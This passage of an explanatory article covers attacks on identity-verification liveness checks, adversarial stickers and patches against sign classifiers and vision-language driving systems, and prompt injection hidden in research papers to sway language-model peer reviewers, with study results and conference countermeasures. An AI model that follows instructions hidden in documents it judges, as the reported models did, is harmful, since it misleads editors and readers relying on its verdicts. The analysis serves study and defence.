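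Identity checks remain seriously vulnerable to forged documents. DHS tested document checks again in 2025, and the trade press reported the results under the headline *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

### How common the attacks are

Official figures that separate false faces in identity checks from other kinds of fraud are hard to find. Companies that sell face checks publish growth rates for deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures or videos made with AI. But a company can detect more deepfakes because it has gained customers or improved its detector, even if attacks have not increased.

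Counts of "deepfake fraud" can also combine attacks on identity checks with scams that deceive people. Xinhua describes a man in Wenzhou who lost nearly 50,000 yuan to a fraudster posing as his friend in a face-swapped video. Because the video fooled a person, the case is not evidence of how well identity checks work.

Court and police cases are better evidence that criminals use false faces against these checks, though they can't show how often. CCTV's *Can "AI face-changing" bypass facial recognition defenses?* (2025) reports that a court in Nanjing tried a man named Fu in 2025 for a fraud that used face-changing software. He used more than 1.95 million items of personal information, but that figure doesn't measure successful logins. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, describes a group that made videos from still photographs to break into accounts on major platforms,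 then sold the personal data it stole to other fraudsters. The group reportedly earned 200,000 yuan before police in Hangzhou arrested four suspects.

### What each defence assumes

A passive liveness test examines ordinary pictures of the applicant for signs of a fake, such as the texture of paper or the edge of a mask. It relies on signs that the model has learned to recognise, so it can miss a new type of mask.

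An active test requires the applicant to do something, such as blink or turn her head, on the assumption that an attacker can't produce the right response in time. The Shanghai videos show that this assumption is weak when the requests are predictable. If there are only four possible movements, an attacker can prepare a clip of each and play them in the order requested. Unusual requests are harder to prepare for, but an attacker using live face-swapping software can perform the movement himself.

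Apps can also try to detect the injection directly by looking for known virtual cameras, emulators, and phones whose owners have removed the built-in restrictions. A virtual camera is a program that other software treats as a real camera, and many people use one to change their background in video calls. These checks work only if the phone gives the app accurate information, and an attacker who controls the phone may be able to forge it, as Methbot's operators did with their browser.

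Device attestation is meant to solve this problem. A protected chip in the phone holds a secret key that even the phone's owner can't read. When the server sends a fresh random number, the phone uses the key to sign a statement that includes the number and describes the state of its operating system and app. The server checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. An attacker can't sign an altered statement, and can't reuse an old one because its number would be wrong.

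Attestation checks where the video came from, so it doesn't help against presentation attacks. An attacker can also defeat it by extracting the key or finding a flaw in the approved software that lets him replace the video. Honest applicants with old or modified phones may fail the check.

NIST requires an encrypted connection, which protects the video between the phone and the server. Encryption would not have helped in Shanghai, where the false video was already on the phone when the app sent it.

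Human reviewers can ask questions and request other evidence, but the Wenzhou case showed that a fake face can fool people too. NIST wants staff who conduct video interviews to look for delays, poor synchronisation and mismatched skin tones. The staff must also make random requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object in front of her face, which may disrupt the false image.

An in-person check rules out camera injection if staff look at the applicant directly. NIST requires them to inspect the face or fingers for unnatural materials. The applicant has to travel and staff have to spend time on the check, so most companies would want to reserve it for people who fail the online one. For those people, NIST also recommends access to a "trusted referee", who is trained to help applicants who can't complete the usual process, including homeless people and victims of identity theft.

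### Test results

Testers measure both the share of attacks that a liveness test accepts as genuine and the share of genuine users it rejects. A system could reach 0% on the first measure by rejecting everyone, so neither figure means much without the other.

In Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, NIST evaluated 82 passive programs for detecting false faces. One leading program missed almost no printed photos or replayed videos, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among extremely accurate leaders in NIST PAD test*. Realistic silicone masks were much harder to detect. Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD, face biometric ID verification* reports that only three programs rejected fewer than 5% of genuine users in the mask tests, and describes a higher rate as unworkable in a real product.

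Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* notes that combining several programs improved the results. Suppose two programs each miss 10% of masks and reject 3% of genuine users, and their errors are independent. If the operator rejects anyone either program flags, only 1% of masks get through, but 5.9% of genuine users are rejected. In practice, the two programs would probably miss some of the same masks, so the gain would be smaller.

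DHS has run more realistic tests, with people using phones. Its first test of liveness systems covered 21 products, with 600 trials by genuine users and 1,200 attacks, according to ID R&D's product page, *IDLive® Face*. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that ID R&D's passive system caught every attack and stayed within DHS's 3% limit for rejecting genuine users on both Android phones. Across the products, however, rejection rates for genuine users still needed improvement.

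In the 2025 test, DHS evaluated 6 active and 12 passive systems. One active system accepted none of the attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Paravision (2026), another vendor, announced that its product was the only passive one to meet all of DHS's thresholds. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that, overall, liveness tests did better than document checks but far worse than face matching.

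DHS anonymised the vendors in its published results. The vendors known by name are mostly those that did well, since they had good reason to identify themselves. A buyer shouldn't assume that a product without such an announcement performed similarly.

If a system catches all 1,200 independent attacks in a test, its true error rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 3/1,200, or 0.25%. But a fraudster can look for a kind of mask that wasn't in the test. These evaluations also measured only presentation attacks, so even the best results are no evidence that a product would have stopped the injected videos in Shanghai.

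### What the standards require

NIST's guidelines, which apply to US federal agencies and which other organisations often adopt, set limits for most parts of a remote face check. The fourth revision, from July 2025, allows these error rates:

| Part of the check | Attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ID document | Up to 10% of forgeries | Up to 10% |
| Liveness | Under 7% of impersonation attempts | No limit |
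| Comparison with the ID photo | Up to 1 in 10,000 | Up to 1 in 100 |
| Injected or forged media | No limit | No limit |

Under the two face tests, an attacker with a mask may succeed up to about 700 times as often as a stranger who shows his own face. If a system only just met the 7% limit and each attempt were independent, the attacker would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Limiting the number of attempts is therefore an important part of the defence.

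The limits also allow many honest people to fail. If a system rejected 10% of genuine documents, 3% of genuine users at the liveness test and 1% at the face comparison, about 14% of honest applicants would fail at least one check, assuming independent errors. NIST also says the face comparison may perform no more than 25% worse for any group by sex, age or skin tone than for the population overall. If it wrongly rejects 0.6% of all users, it may reject at most 0.75% of any group.

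How strict a company should be depends partly on whether it can undo a mistake. Raff and colleagues point out that an honest person who receives a loan by mistake may return the money, or a court can make her return it, whereas a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. A company therefore has reason to tolerate more rejections before making a large, irreversible payment than before opening an account with a low limit.

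To counter injection, NIST requires companies to use technical controls that increase confidence in the source of the video, such as detecting virtual cameras, emulators and modified phones. Companies must also analyse all submitted media for signs of forgery. NIST recommends device attestation but doesn't require it. Companies must record which forgeries they tested and how many their software missed, and show the results on request to the organisations that rely on their checks, but NIST sets no minimum score.

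The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has turned the guidelines into criteria that an assessor can check. It published the criteria for identity proofing in March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

Certificates for presentation attacks and for injection are based on different standards. NIST requires liveness tests to follow the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, which covers presentation attacks. NIST's section on injection names no equivalent standard, so two companies can meet the injection requirement with tests of very different difficulty. A European technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers injection, and iProov (2026), which sells face checks, advises buyers to ask for evaluations under both. The advice is sensible, but iProov stands to gain from it because it advertises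 its product as the only one to achieve a particular laboratory's "Level 4" evaluation.

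## Altered road signs and models trained to resist small changes

An adversarial example can mislead a model even though people still recognise the object, whereas a mask or an injected video gets past a face check by looking like the right person. A stop sign with a few stickers on it still looks like a stop sign to a driver, but an image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, may label it a speed limit sign.

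### Searching for a harmful change

Developers train a classifier by adjusting its weights to lower its loss, a number that measures error. The loss is low when the classifier gives the right class a high probability. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to raise the loss. If x is the picture, y the right class and δ the change, the attacker looks for the δ that maximises

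L(f(x + δ), y),

usually with a limit ε on how much any colour value may change. The gradient shows whether a higher or a lower value at each point would raise the loss. The attacker moves every value slightly in the harmful direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats. To get a particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit 45", he lowers the loss for that class instead.

A barely visible change can work because a picture contains so many numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, three for each pixel. Suppose a linear model gives each value a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, and the attacker changes every value by 8/255 of the full range, or about 3%. If he always chooses the direction that helps him, the effects on the score add up to

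3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 4.8.

If he chooses directions at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the total is typically about 0.09. Neural networks aren't linear, but over small changes they are often close enough to linear for the search to work.

### The stop-sign stickers

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) applied this search to real road signs. It appeared at a conference in 2018 and became the standard example of the problem.

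A real sign is harder to attack than an image file. The camera approaches it from changing distances and angles, and the attacker can't control the background. A very faint pattern may not register on the camera at all, and printers can't reproduce every colour. The researchers included these difficulties in the search by minimising

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*).

M is a mask that confines the change to certain parts of the sign, and the first term keeps the change small. NPS penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The last term is the average loss for the attacker's chosen class, y*, over many pictures xᵢ of the sign in different conditions. Tᵢ shifts and tilts the stickers to match each picture. A single set of stickers therefore has to work from many viewpoints. The researchers shaped some masks like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs.

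They tested the altered signs on two classifiers, one trained on American signs and the other mostly on German ones. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier identified the altered stop sign as the chosen speed limit and had recognised the unaltered sign in the same conditions.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Success in still photos | Success in drive-by video |
|---|---|---|---|
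| Printed poster over the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers like abstract art | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers like graffiti | American | 67% | – |
| Stickers like abstract art | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The still photos covered 15 combinations of angle and distance (5 to 40 feet), so "100%" means 15 successes. Some were narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the American classifier gave the speed limit sign a probability of 37% and the stop sign 31%.

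The conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers had built both classifiers and had full access to them. They cropped each picture by hand so that the sign always filled the frame as the attack required. For the video, they fixed a phone to a car and drove towards the sign on a straight road at no more than 20 miles an hour. They did not test whether any car would fail to stop.

With the pictures cropped less precisely, the stickers produced the chosen speed limit in an average of 70% of cases on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. The American classifier gave some wrong answer in 90% of cases, and the German one in 100%. Any label other than "stop" could be dangerous for a car approaching a junction.

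Before a car can classify a sign, it also has to find it, using software called a detector that searches the whole scene for objects. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a reply to the experiment, found that such signs did not fool the standard detectors in use at the time. Eykholt and colleagues answered that detectors were outside the scope of their paper, and that an improved version of their method had since fooled one. Neither side had tested a commercial car.

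### What happened with commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. The researchers had no access to the car's model, but they reported that their altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled the car in real driving. The result showed that the attack was possible, but one success is little evidence of how many cars are vulnerable.

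*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang et al., 2024) tested published attacks on four commercial cars. Only two of the 30 combinations tested worked, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Both successes were against the stop-sign recognition of the same car. An attacker who can choose a target might still find the vulnerable car, but someone who put up one of these signs at random would probably achieve nothing.

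One reason for the difference is that the cars don't treat each picture separately. Three of the four remembered a sign for 60 seconds after recognising it. To hide a stop sign from such a car, the attacker has to prevent every correct reading on the way to the junction, because the car remembers the sign after a single one. Suppose the camera takes 20 usable pictures and the stickers hide the sign in each picture with a probability of 90%. If the pictures are independent, the chance of hiding the sign in all 20 is

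0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

If the stickers worked or failed independently in each picture, a paper that counted pictures would report a 90% success rate for an attack that fails on about seven approaches out of eight. In practice, neighbouring pictures look much alike, so the stickers tend to work or fail in several in a row, and the true success rate per approach would be somewhere between 12% and 90%.

Memory instead helps an attacker who wants the car to recognise a sign that isn't there. If a fake sign is convincing in only 10% of the pictures, the car has about an 88% chance of accepting it at least once in 20 pictures, and then keeps it in memory. A manufacturer could require several matching readings before the car accepts a sign. This would make it harder to fake a sign but easier to hide a real one, because the car would need several correct readings of the real sign too.

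Eykholt and colleagues had instead assumed that the car takes a majority vote over the frames. Stickers that worked in 84.8% of the frames would easily fool such a car. But they would fail against a car with a memory if it read the sign correctly in even one of the remaining frames.

### Driving systems built on vision-language models

Some newer research systems use a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. The model describes the road and recommends an action, such as braking. Researchers have studied whether a pattern with no readable instruction, placed on a roadside advertisement, could change the recommendation. Words on a sign can also mislead such a system, as The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports.

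In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested three such systems in a driving simulator. In one scenario, the car drove at 30 km/h towards a crossing with a pedestrian on it, and the pattern filled an advertising panel on a bus shelter. In the other, the car drove along a motorway at 85 km/h with a concrete barrier on its right, and the pattern was on a billboard.

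The attacker could submit pictures to the system and read its answers, but had no access to its weights or gradients. The attacker therefore started with random noise, tried small variations and moved towards those that brought the answer closer to a chosen sentence, such as a statement that the road was clear and the driver should accelerate. Each pattern took about 6,000 queries, according to the paper.

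| System | Unsafe advice without the pattern | Unsafe advice with the pattern | Pedestrian mentioned without the pattern | Pedestrian mentioned with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 76.0% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 73.5% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

The percentages are shares of the frames taken as the car approached. The figures for unsafe advice combine both scenarios, while those for mentioning pedestrians come from the crossing alone. At the crossing, LeapVAD gave unsafe advice in 68.4% of frames and mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2%. If both figures cover the same frames, it must have done both in at least 16.6% of them. Fernandez and colleagues take such results as a sign that the pattern can corrupt the model's reasoning even when the model detects the danger. But they counted mentions by searching for words such as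 "person" and "crossing", so a sentence saying that the crossing was empty would also have counted.

They also found that the errors lasted an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, and concluded that comparing a few neighbouring frames would not stop the attack. The longest reported average, 7.8 frames, comes from the highway scenario and is hard to reconcile with its timings. A car travelling at 85 km/h covers the last 80 metres to the billboard in 3.4 seconds, which allows about seven frames at the stated interval of half a second. The pattern could not have misled the system for 7.8 frames unless the car slowed down.

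An attacker may not need to know which model a car uses to design a pattern that works against it. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, tested each pattern on the systems it wasn't made for. The patterns kept 73% to 91% of their effect. For example, a pattern that succeeded in 80% of frames on the system it was made for and kept 80% of its effect would succeed in 64% of frames on another. Patterns transferred best between systems with similar image-processing components, so changing only the language model may offer little protection.

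These results are not comparable with the tests on commercial cars, although they look much worse for the defender. The three systems are research models with public code and a single camera, and in the simulator the attacker knew roughly what the car would see. The researchers acknowledge that a simulator can't reproduce all the complexity of real roads and that tests on a closed track are still needed.

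Systems with several cameras may be harder to mislead by altering one small area, because they can combine evidence from several views. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) describes a contest to attack models that answer questions about scenes filmed by six cameras. In the second phase, the organisers kept the target model hidden.

Results can also depend heavily on the road. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed patterns against four planners, models that turn camera pictures directly into a path for the car. On one recorded drive, a pattern designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four, while a random texture left their collision rates unchanged. Across a larger set of drives, the designed pattern had little effect on one of the planners. *Off the Rails* warns against calling that planner robust, because it did badly when the researchers altered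 the image files directly.

According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), black-and-white stripes can make a vehicle misjudge how far away an obstacle is. Software that uses two cameras finds the same point in both pictures and uses the shift in its position to calculate how far away it is. On a striped surface many points look the same, so the software may match the wrong ones. If the correct shift is 20 pixels and the software finds 15, an obstacle 15 metres away appears to be 20 metres away.

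Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) built a display that shows patterns in near-infrared light, which some cameras record but people can't see. An attacker can switch it on remotely. They report high success rates with two real signs and 12 sign classifiers at distances of up to 20 metres. A simple defence is a lens filter, which can block the light.

### Why many defences failed

Stickers reflect ordinary light, so a filter doesn't help against them, and researchers have tried to make the models themselves more robust. Many published defences only made the models seem robust, by making the gradient useless to existing attacks. Tiny gradients had a similar effect on the neural networks in the PDF experiment.

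Some defences round every colour value to one of a few levels before the classifier receives the picture. The rounding removes most tiny changes, so the calculated gradient is zero and doesn't show an attacker how to alter the picture. An adaptive attacker can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding, then test the altered picture on the complete system. Other defences resize or shift the picture at random, so that the gradient differs each time. The attacker can then average over many random versions, just as the sticker designers averaged over viewpoints. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* used methods like these to break seven of nine defences.

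Researchers have little reason to spend weeks breaking a defence of their own that seems to work.

Croce and Hein tried to make testing less dependent on such effort with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. Two of its four attacks follow the gradients of different loss functions, and a third looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth uses no gradients and changes square patches of the picture by trial and error, so a defence can't stop it just by hiding the gradient. A model is counted as robust on a picture only if all four attacks fail.

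Croce and Hein then retested more than 50 published models. The models' accuracy under attack was often more than 10 percentage points lower than the original papers had reported, according to *Auto-ART* (2026). AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. But it is a fixed set of four attacks, and a defence could stop all four without removing the weakness. Even a good score is therefore only an upper limit on a model's accuracy against the best possible attacker.

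Research on road signs still uses easier tests. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) compared ten defences against shadows, light and stickers. The sticker attack reduced the accuracy of four undefended classifiers on German signs from 96–99% to 50–67%. The paper's own method, which uses written descriptions of the signs during training, raised accuracy on the stickered signs by 2 to 5 points. Compressing the images as JPEG files raised one classifier's accuracy by nearly 9 points and lowered another's by 9.

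The researchers made all the altered pictures in advance, using other models, and didn't adapt them to any defence. Their method was the only one that improved every result, but its gains of 2 to 5 points could easily disappear against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has held up better than most defences. It adds attacks to the training process, so that the model learns from altered pictures with the correct labels. Madry and colleagues expressed the aim as a minimum over the model's weights θ of the worst loss within a permitted change:

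min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

For the inner maximum, which is the attacker's problem, the training software holds the weights fixed and searches for the change to each picture that raises the loss most. It often takes ten gradient steps, and brings any value that has moved too far back within the limit. It then turns to the outer minimum, the developer's problem, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. The whole process repeats with new pictures. With ten steps of search, each round of training takes roughly 11 times as much calculation as usual.

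The effect is easiest to see in the linear model with 3,072 small weights, where the attacker could move the score by 4.8. Suppose another model uses only the 100 most informative values and gives each a weight of 0.3 or −0.3. The same attacker can now move the score by only

100 × 0.3 × 8/255 ≈ 0.9.

The second model is harder to mislead, but it ignores any useful information in the other 2,972 values, so it is likely to make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. The robust scoring rule in Nairobi also gave up some information to make manipulation harder.

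Longer training can make a model less able to resist attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a network whose accuracy against attacks on new pictures rose sharply about halfway through training, then fell. The network had begun to fit the attacks on its training pictures too closely. A developer who checks only the training pictures would not notice the decline. The inner search can also miss the most damaging change to a picture, so even a well-trained model isn't proven safe.

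Researchers most often compare robust models on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes and cats. In these tests, an attacker may usually change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the robust models in RobustBench with ordinary ones.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
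|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary CIFAR-10 model | 99.5% | Not given |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 model | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Average of 98 robust CIFAR-10 models | 87.5% | 53.4% |

The ranking's entries run to 2024, so newer models may have improved on these scores. But after years of work on ten classes of tiny photographs, the best robust model still got about a quarter of the attacked pictures wrong. On ImageNet, which has many more pictures in finer detail, 30 robust models averaged 73.1% on unaltered pictures and 46.7% under attack, although the attacker could change each value by only half as much as in the test on tiny photographs. The best ordinary ImageNet model scored 91% on unaltered pictures.

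The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 points more accurate on unaltered pictures than the most robust one. Out of a million such pictures, the ordinary model gets 5,000 wrong and the robust one 64,000. If attacks always defeat the ordinary model and all mistakes do equal harm, the robust model is better only when more than about 7.3% of pictures are attacks. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as another mistake, that threshold falls to about 0.8%. An operator who faces only a few attacks in every 10,000 pictures would be worse off with the robust model unless each successful attack did far more than ten times the harm of another mistake.

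Only part of the gap is due to adversarial training, because the best ordinary models also use stronger designs. When Bunzel compared the robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the average gap fell from 12 points to 7.6. The smaller figure is more useful to a developer who has already chosen a design and wants to know how much they would lose through robust training, and the 12-point figure to a buyer who can choose any model.

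### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee that no attack within a certain distance can change the answer. Instead of classifying a picture once, the system makes many copies, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise follows the normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of σ for every colour value. If p₁ is the probability of the most common answer and p₂ the probability of the runner-up, the answer can't change as long as the total size of the attacker's change is less than

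R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

R is the certified radius. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of a normal distribution lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the average. By symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, and 90% of the noisy copies come out as "stop sign" and 10% as "speed limit". The radius is

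R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The reason is easiest to see if the boundary between the two answers is flat. If 90% of the noisy copies land on the "stop sign" side, the original picture must be 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, which is a distance of 0.64 when σ is 0.5. An attacker who moves the picture 0.3 towards the boundary reduces the share of "stop sign" votes to about 75%. At 0.64 the picture reaches the boundary and the votes are tied. The boundary of a real neural network is not flat, but a proof shows that no other shape would let the attacker win the vote with a smaller change. The guarantee therefore holds for any classifier, even one whose inner workings nobody understands, and against an attacker who knows everything about it.

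The system can only estimate the probabilities, because it classifies a limited number of copies. If 900 out of 1,000 votes are for "stop sign", a careful operator might assume only that the true probability is at least 87%. The radius then falls to about 0.56. Classifying more copies would improve the estimate but take longer, which matters in a moving car.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same share of votes. It also hides more of the picture, so the classifier makes more mistakes and the votes become less one-sided. Developers can reduce these mistakes by training the classifier on noisy pictures, but it still can't use fine details that the noise hides.

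### Changes outside the radius

The radius measures total change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. With a radius of 0.64, an attacker can change every value in a picture with 3,072 values by about 3 levels out of 255. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the attacker can change every value by less than half a level.

A sticker changes a small area a great deal. If it covers 10 by 10 pixels and changes each of their 300 colour values by 0.5, the total is

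0.5 × √300 ≈ 8.7,

or more than 13 times the certified radius. The answer might still be right, but the guarantee says nothing about it. The same is true of the CIFAR-10 scores for adversarial training, which apply only to attackers who change each value by at most 8 levels.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested a vote over noisy copies as one of the defences against stickers. Compared with the undefended classifiers, the vote raised accuracy by 0.4 points in one case and lowered it by 0.7, 6.0 and 6.6 points in the others. The classifiers had not been trained on noisy pictures, and such training might have helped. The researchers also didn't calculate any certified radius, so the results don't contradict the theorem.

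A certificate doesn't show that an answer is correct. If the classifier confidently mistakes an unaltered stop sign for a speed limit sign, the wrong answer can have a large certified radius.

The idea of a small change doesn't make sense for forged data. When Methbot's servers gave espn.com as a page's address, they forged the whole entry. There is no natural way to add a little noise to a website's name or to measure how far one name is from another. Even a model that resisted every small change would have accepted the forged address, because a genuine request from ESPN would contain the same address.

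## Hidden instructions to language models that judge documents and ads

Adding one sentence to a research paper can change a language model's verdict from rejection to acceptance. The sentence may simply tell the model to praise the paper. This technique is called prompt injection, which means placing text in material that a language model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. Scammers and sellers have tried the same thing on models that check ads or choose products.

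### One stream of words

A journal editor who asks a language model to review a paper supplies only part of the text that the model receives. The service adds its own general rules, and the editor's request comes with the paper itself. According to *ChatGPT* (2025), a study of hidden instructions in peer review, many services join these parts into a single text. The model then writes its review one word or part of a word at a time, and the probability of each next word depends on everything before it:

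P(next word | rules + request + paper).

Services usually mark where each part of the input begins, and training teaches the model to follow the rules and the request rather than the paper. But the markers are also text, and the model has no separate channel for instructions. A sentence in the paper that is worded like a request can therefore affect the review much as a real request would.

An instruction hidden in a paper can change a language model's task from judging the paper to praising it. A spam filter that adds up word weights doesn't have this weakness, because it stores the weights separately from the email. A spammer who adds good words can lower the score but can't change how the filter calculates it. Each added good word lowers the score further, but repeating an instruction may not strengthen its effect. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) put between one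 and nine copies of an instruction in a paper and found that more copies did not consistently have a greater effect.

### Requests hidden in research papers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that 17 papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, contained hidden requests for favourable reviews. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including KAIST in South Korea, Waseda University in Japan and Columbia University in the United States. The requests were in white text or extremely small letters, so a human reader sees blank space, but software that extracts the text from the file picks up the words.

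The psychologist Zhicheng Lin found 18 such papers by searching the site for typical phrases. Lin sorted the requests by content in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025). Ten asked for a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three gave the model an outline of the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Seven papers used identical wording, and Lin suspects that authors copied it from each other. The journal Nature also counted 18 papers, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Nature's count of institutions is higher than Nikkei Asia's at least partly because Nikkei Asia counted only lead authors.

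These numbers are minimums, because a search for known phrases misses new ones and an author could include the request only in the version sent to reviewers. Lin found no examples on four other preprint sites or in published, peer-reviewed papers. But the organisers of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, found a handful among papers they had already accepted for 2025. In November 2026, the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a biomechanics article after its authors confirmed that they had inserted hidden instructions, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026).

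When Nikkei Asia contacted authors, a co-author at KAIST called the hidden request inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from ICML. A Waseda professor defended the practice as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Many conferences forbid reviewers to use AI, so in his view the request was a trap for those who broke the rules.

Lin's reply is convincing. Someone who only wanted to catch lazy reviewers could have hidden a harmless instruction, such as one to review a different paper, but all the requests Lin found would have helped the author. ICML's *Publication Ethics* makes a similar argument by comparing the author to someone who tries to bribe a reviewer. Offering the bribe is misconduct even though the reviewer isn't supposed to accept it. ICML's organisers reported the authors to the conference's oversight committee and board. They did not reject the papers,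 because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably made travel arrangements. ICLR, another machine learning conference, classified hidden instructions as research misconduct in its 2026 rules.

Publishers had mostly made rules for reviewers. Elsevier banned AI in peer review, while Springer Nature allowed limited use. Lin cites a survey of the top 100 medical journals, of which 46% prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed it under certain conditions and 22% gave no guidance.

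### Conferences that set the trap themselves

In 2026, ICML's organisers hid harmless instructions of the kind Lin had described. Reviewers had agreed either to avoid language models or to use them only for limited purposes. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers caught reviewers in the first group who used models anyway. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction to include both in the review. The chance of drawing a given pair is less than one in ten billion, so a review that contained both phrases had almost certainly come from a model. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had only noticed the instruction and mentioned it.

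The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, from 506 reviewers. They rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers, who had been reviewing in return for having their own work considered. The real number of violations is probably higher, because reviewers could remove the instruction or rewrite the model's answer, and the method was public for almost the entire review period.

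NeurIPS, a third machine learning conference, used hidden instructions later that year. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer saw the instructions because he sometimes converts papers to Word files. He mistakenly believed the paper's authors had inserted them and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew his objection after he found similar text in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing it online. Auer also objected that the method treats reviewers as suspects.

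In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed ICML's hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. However, a model can include two odd phrases and still write an honest review, so one that obeys this instruction might still ignore a request for praise.

### How much the scores change

Li and colleagues had 12 models each review 898 papers from three conferences twice, once as submitted and once with a single hidden instruction asking for a positive review. The file contained the instruction, but an altered font displayed it to readers as an ordinary copyright notice. The other conditions were the same, so any consistent difference in the reviews should be due to the instruction.

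They looked at papers that a model had first scored below 8 out of 10, and treated 8 as good enough for acceptance. The table gives results for some of the models on about 300 ICLR 2025 papers.

| Model | First scored below 8 | Of these, score rose | Of these, reached 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.7% | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 7.3% | 0.4% |
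| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 74.3% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.8% | 75.6% | 63.4% |

The instruction had a large effect on the Gemini models and little effect on GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. The small figures may still overstate it, because Li and colleagues report how many scores rose but not how many fell. Commercial models can give slightly different answers to the same text, so some scores would probably have risen without the instruction. Results also varied by conference. GPT-4o-mini raised the scores of 94.1% of its low-scoring NeurIPS 2022 papers to at least 8, compared with 25.8% for ICLR 2025.

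The instruction could raise only a few papers to a score of 8 or higher with Gemini 3 Flash. The model had already given 86.7% of the ICLR papers at least that score, although the conference had rejected about a quarter of them. The instruction raised another 8.3% of the papers to that level, for a total of about 95% if none of the others fell below it. An editor who relied on this model would have accepted most of the weak papers even without manipulation.

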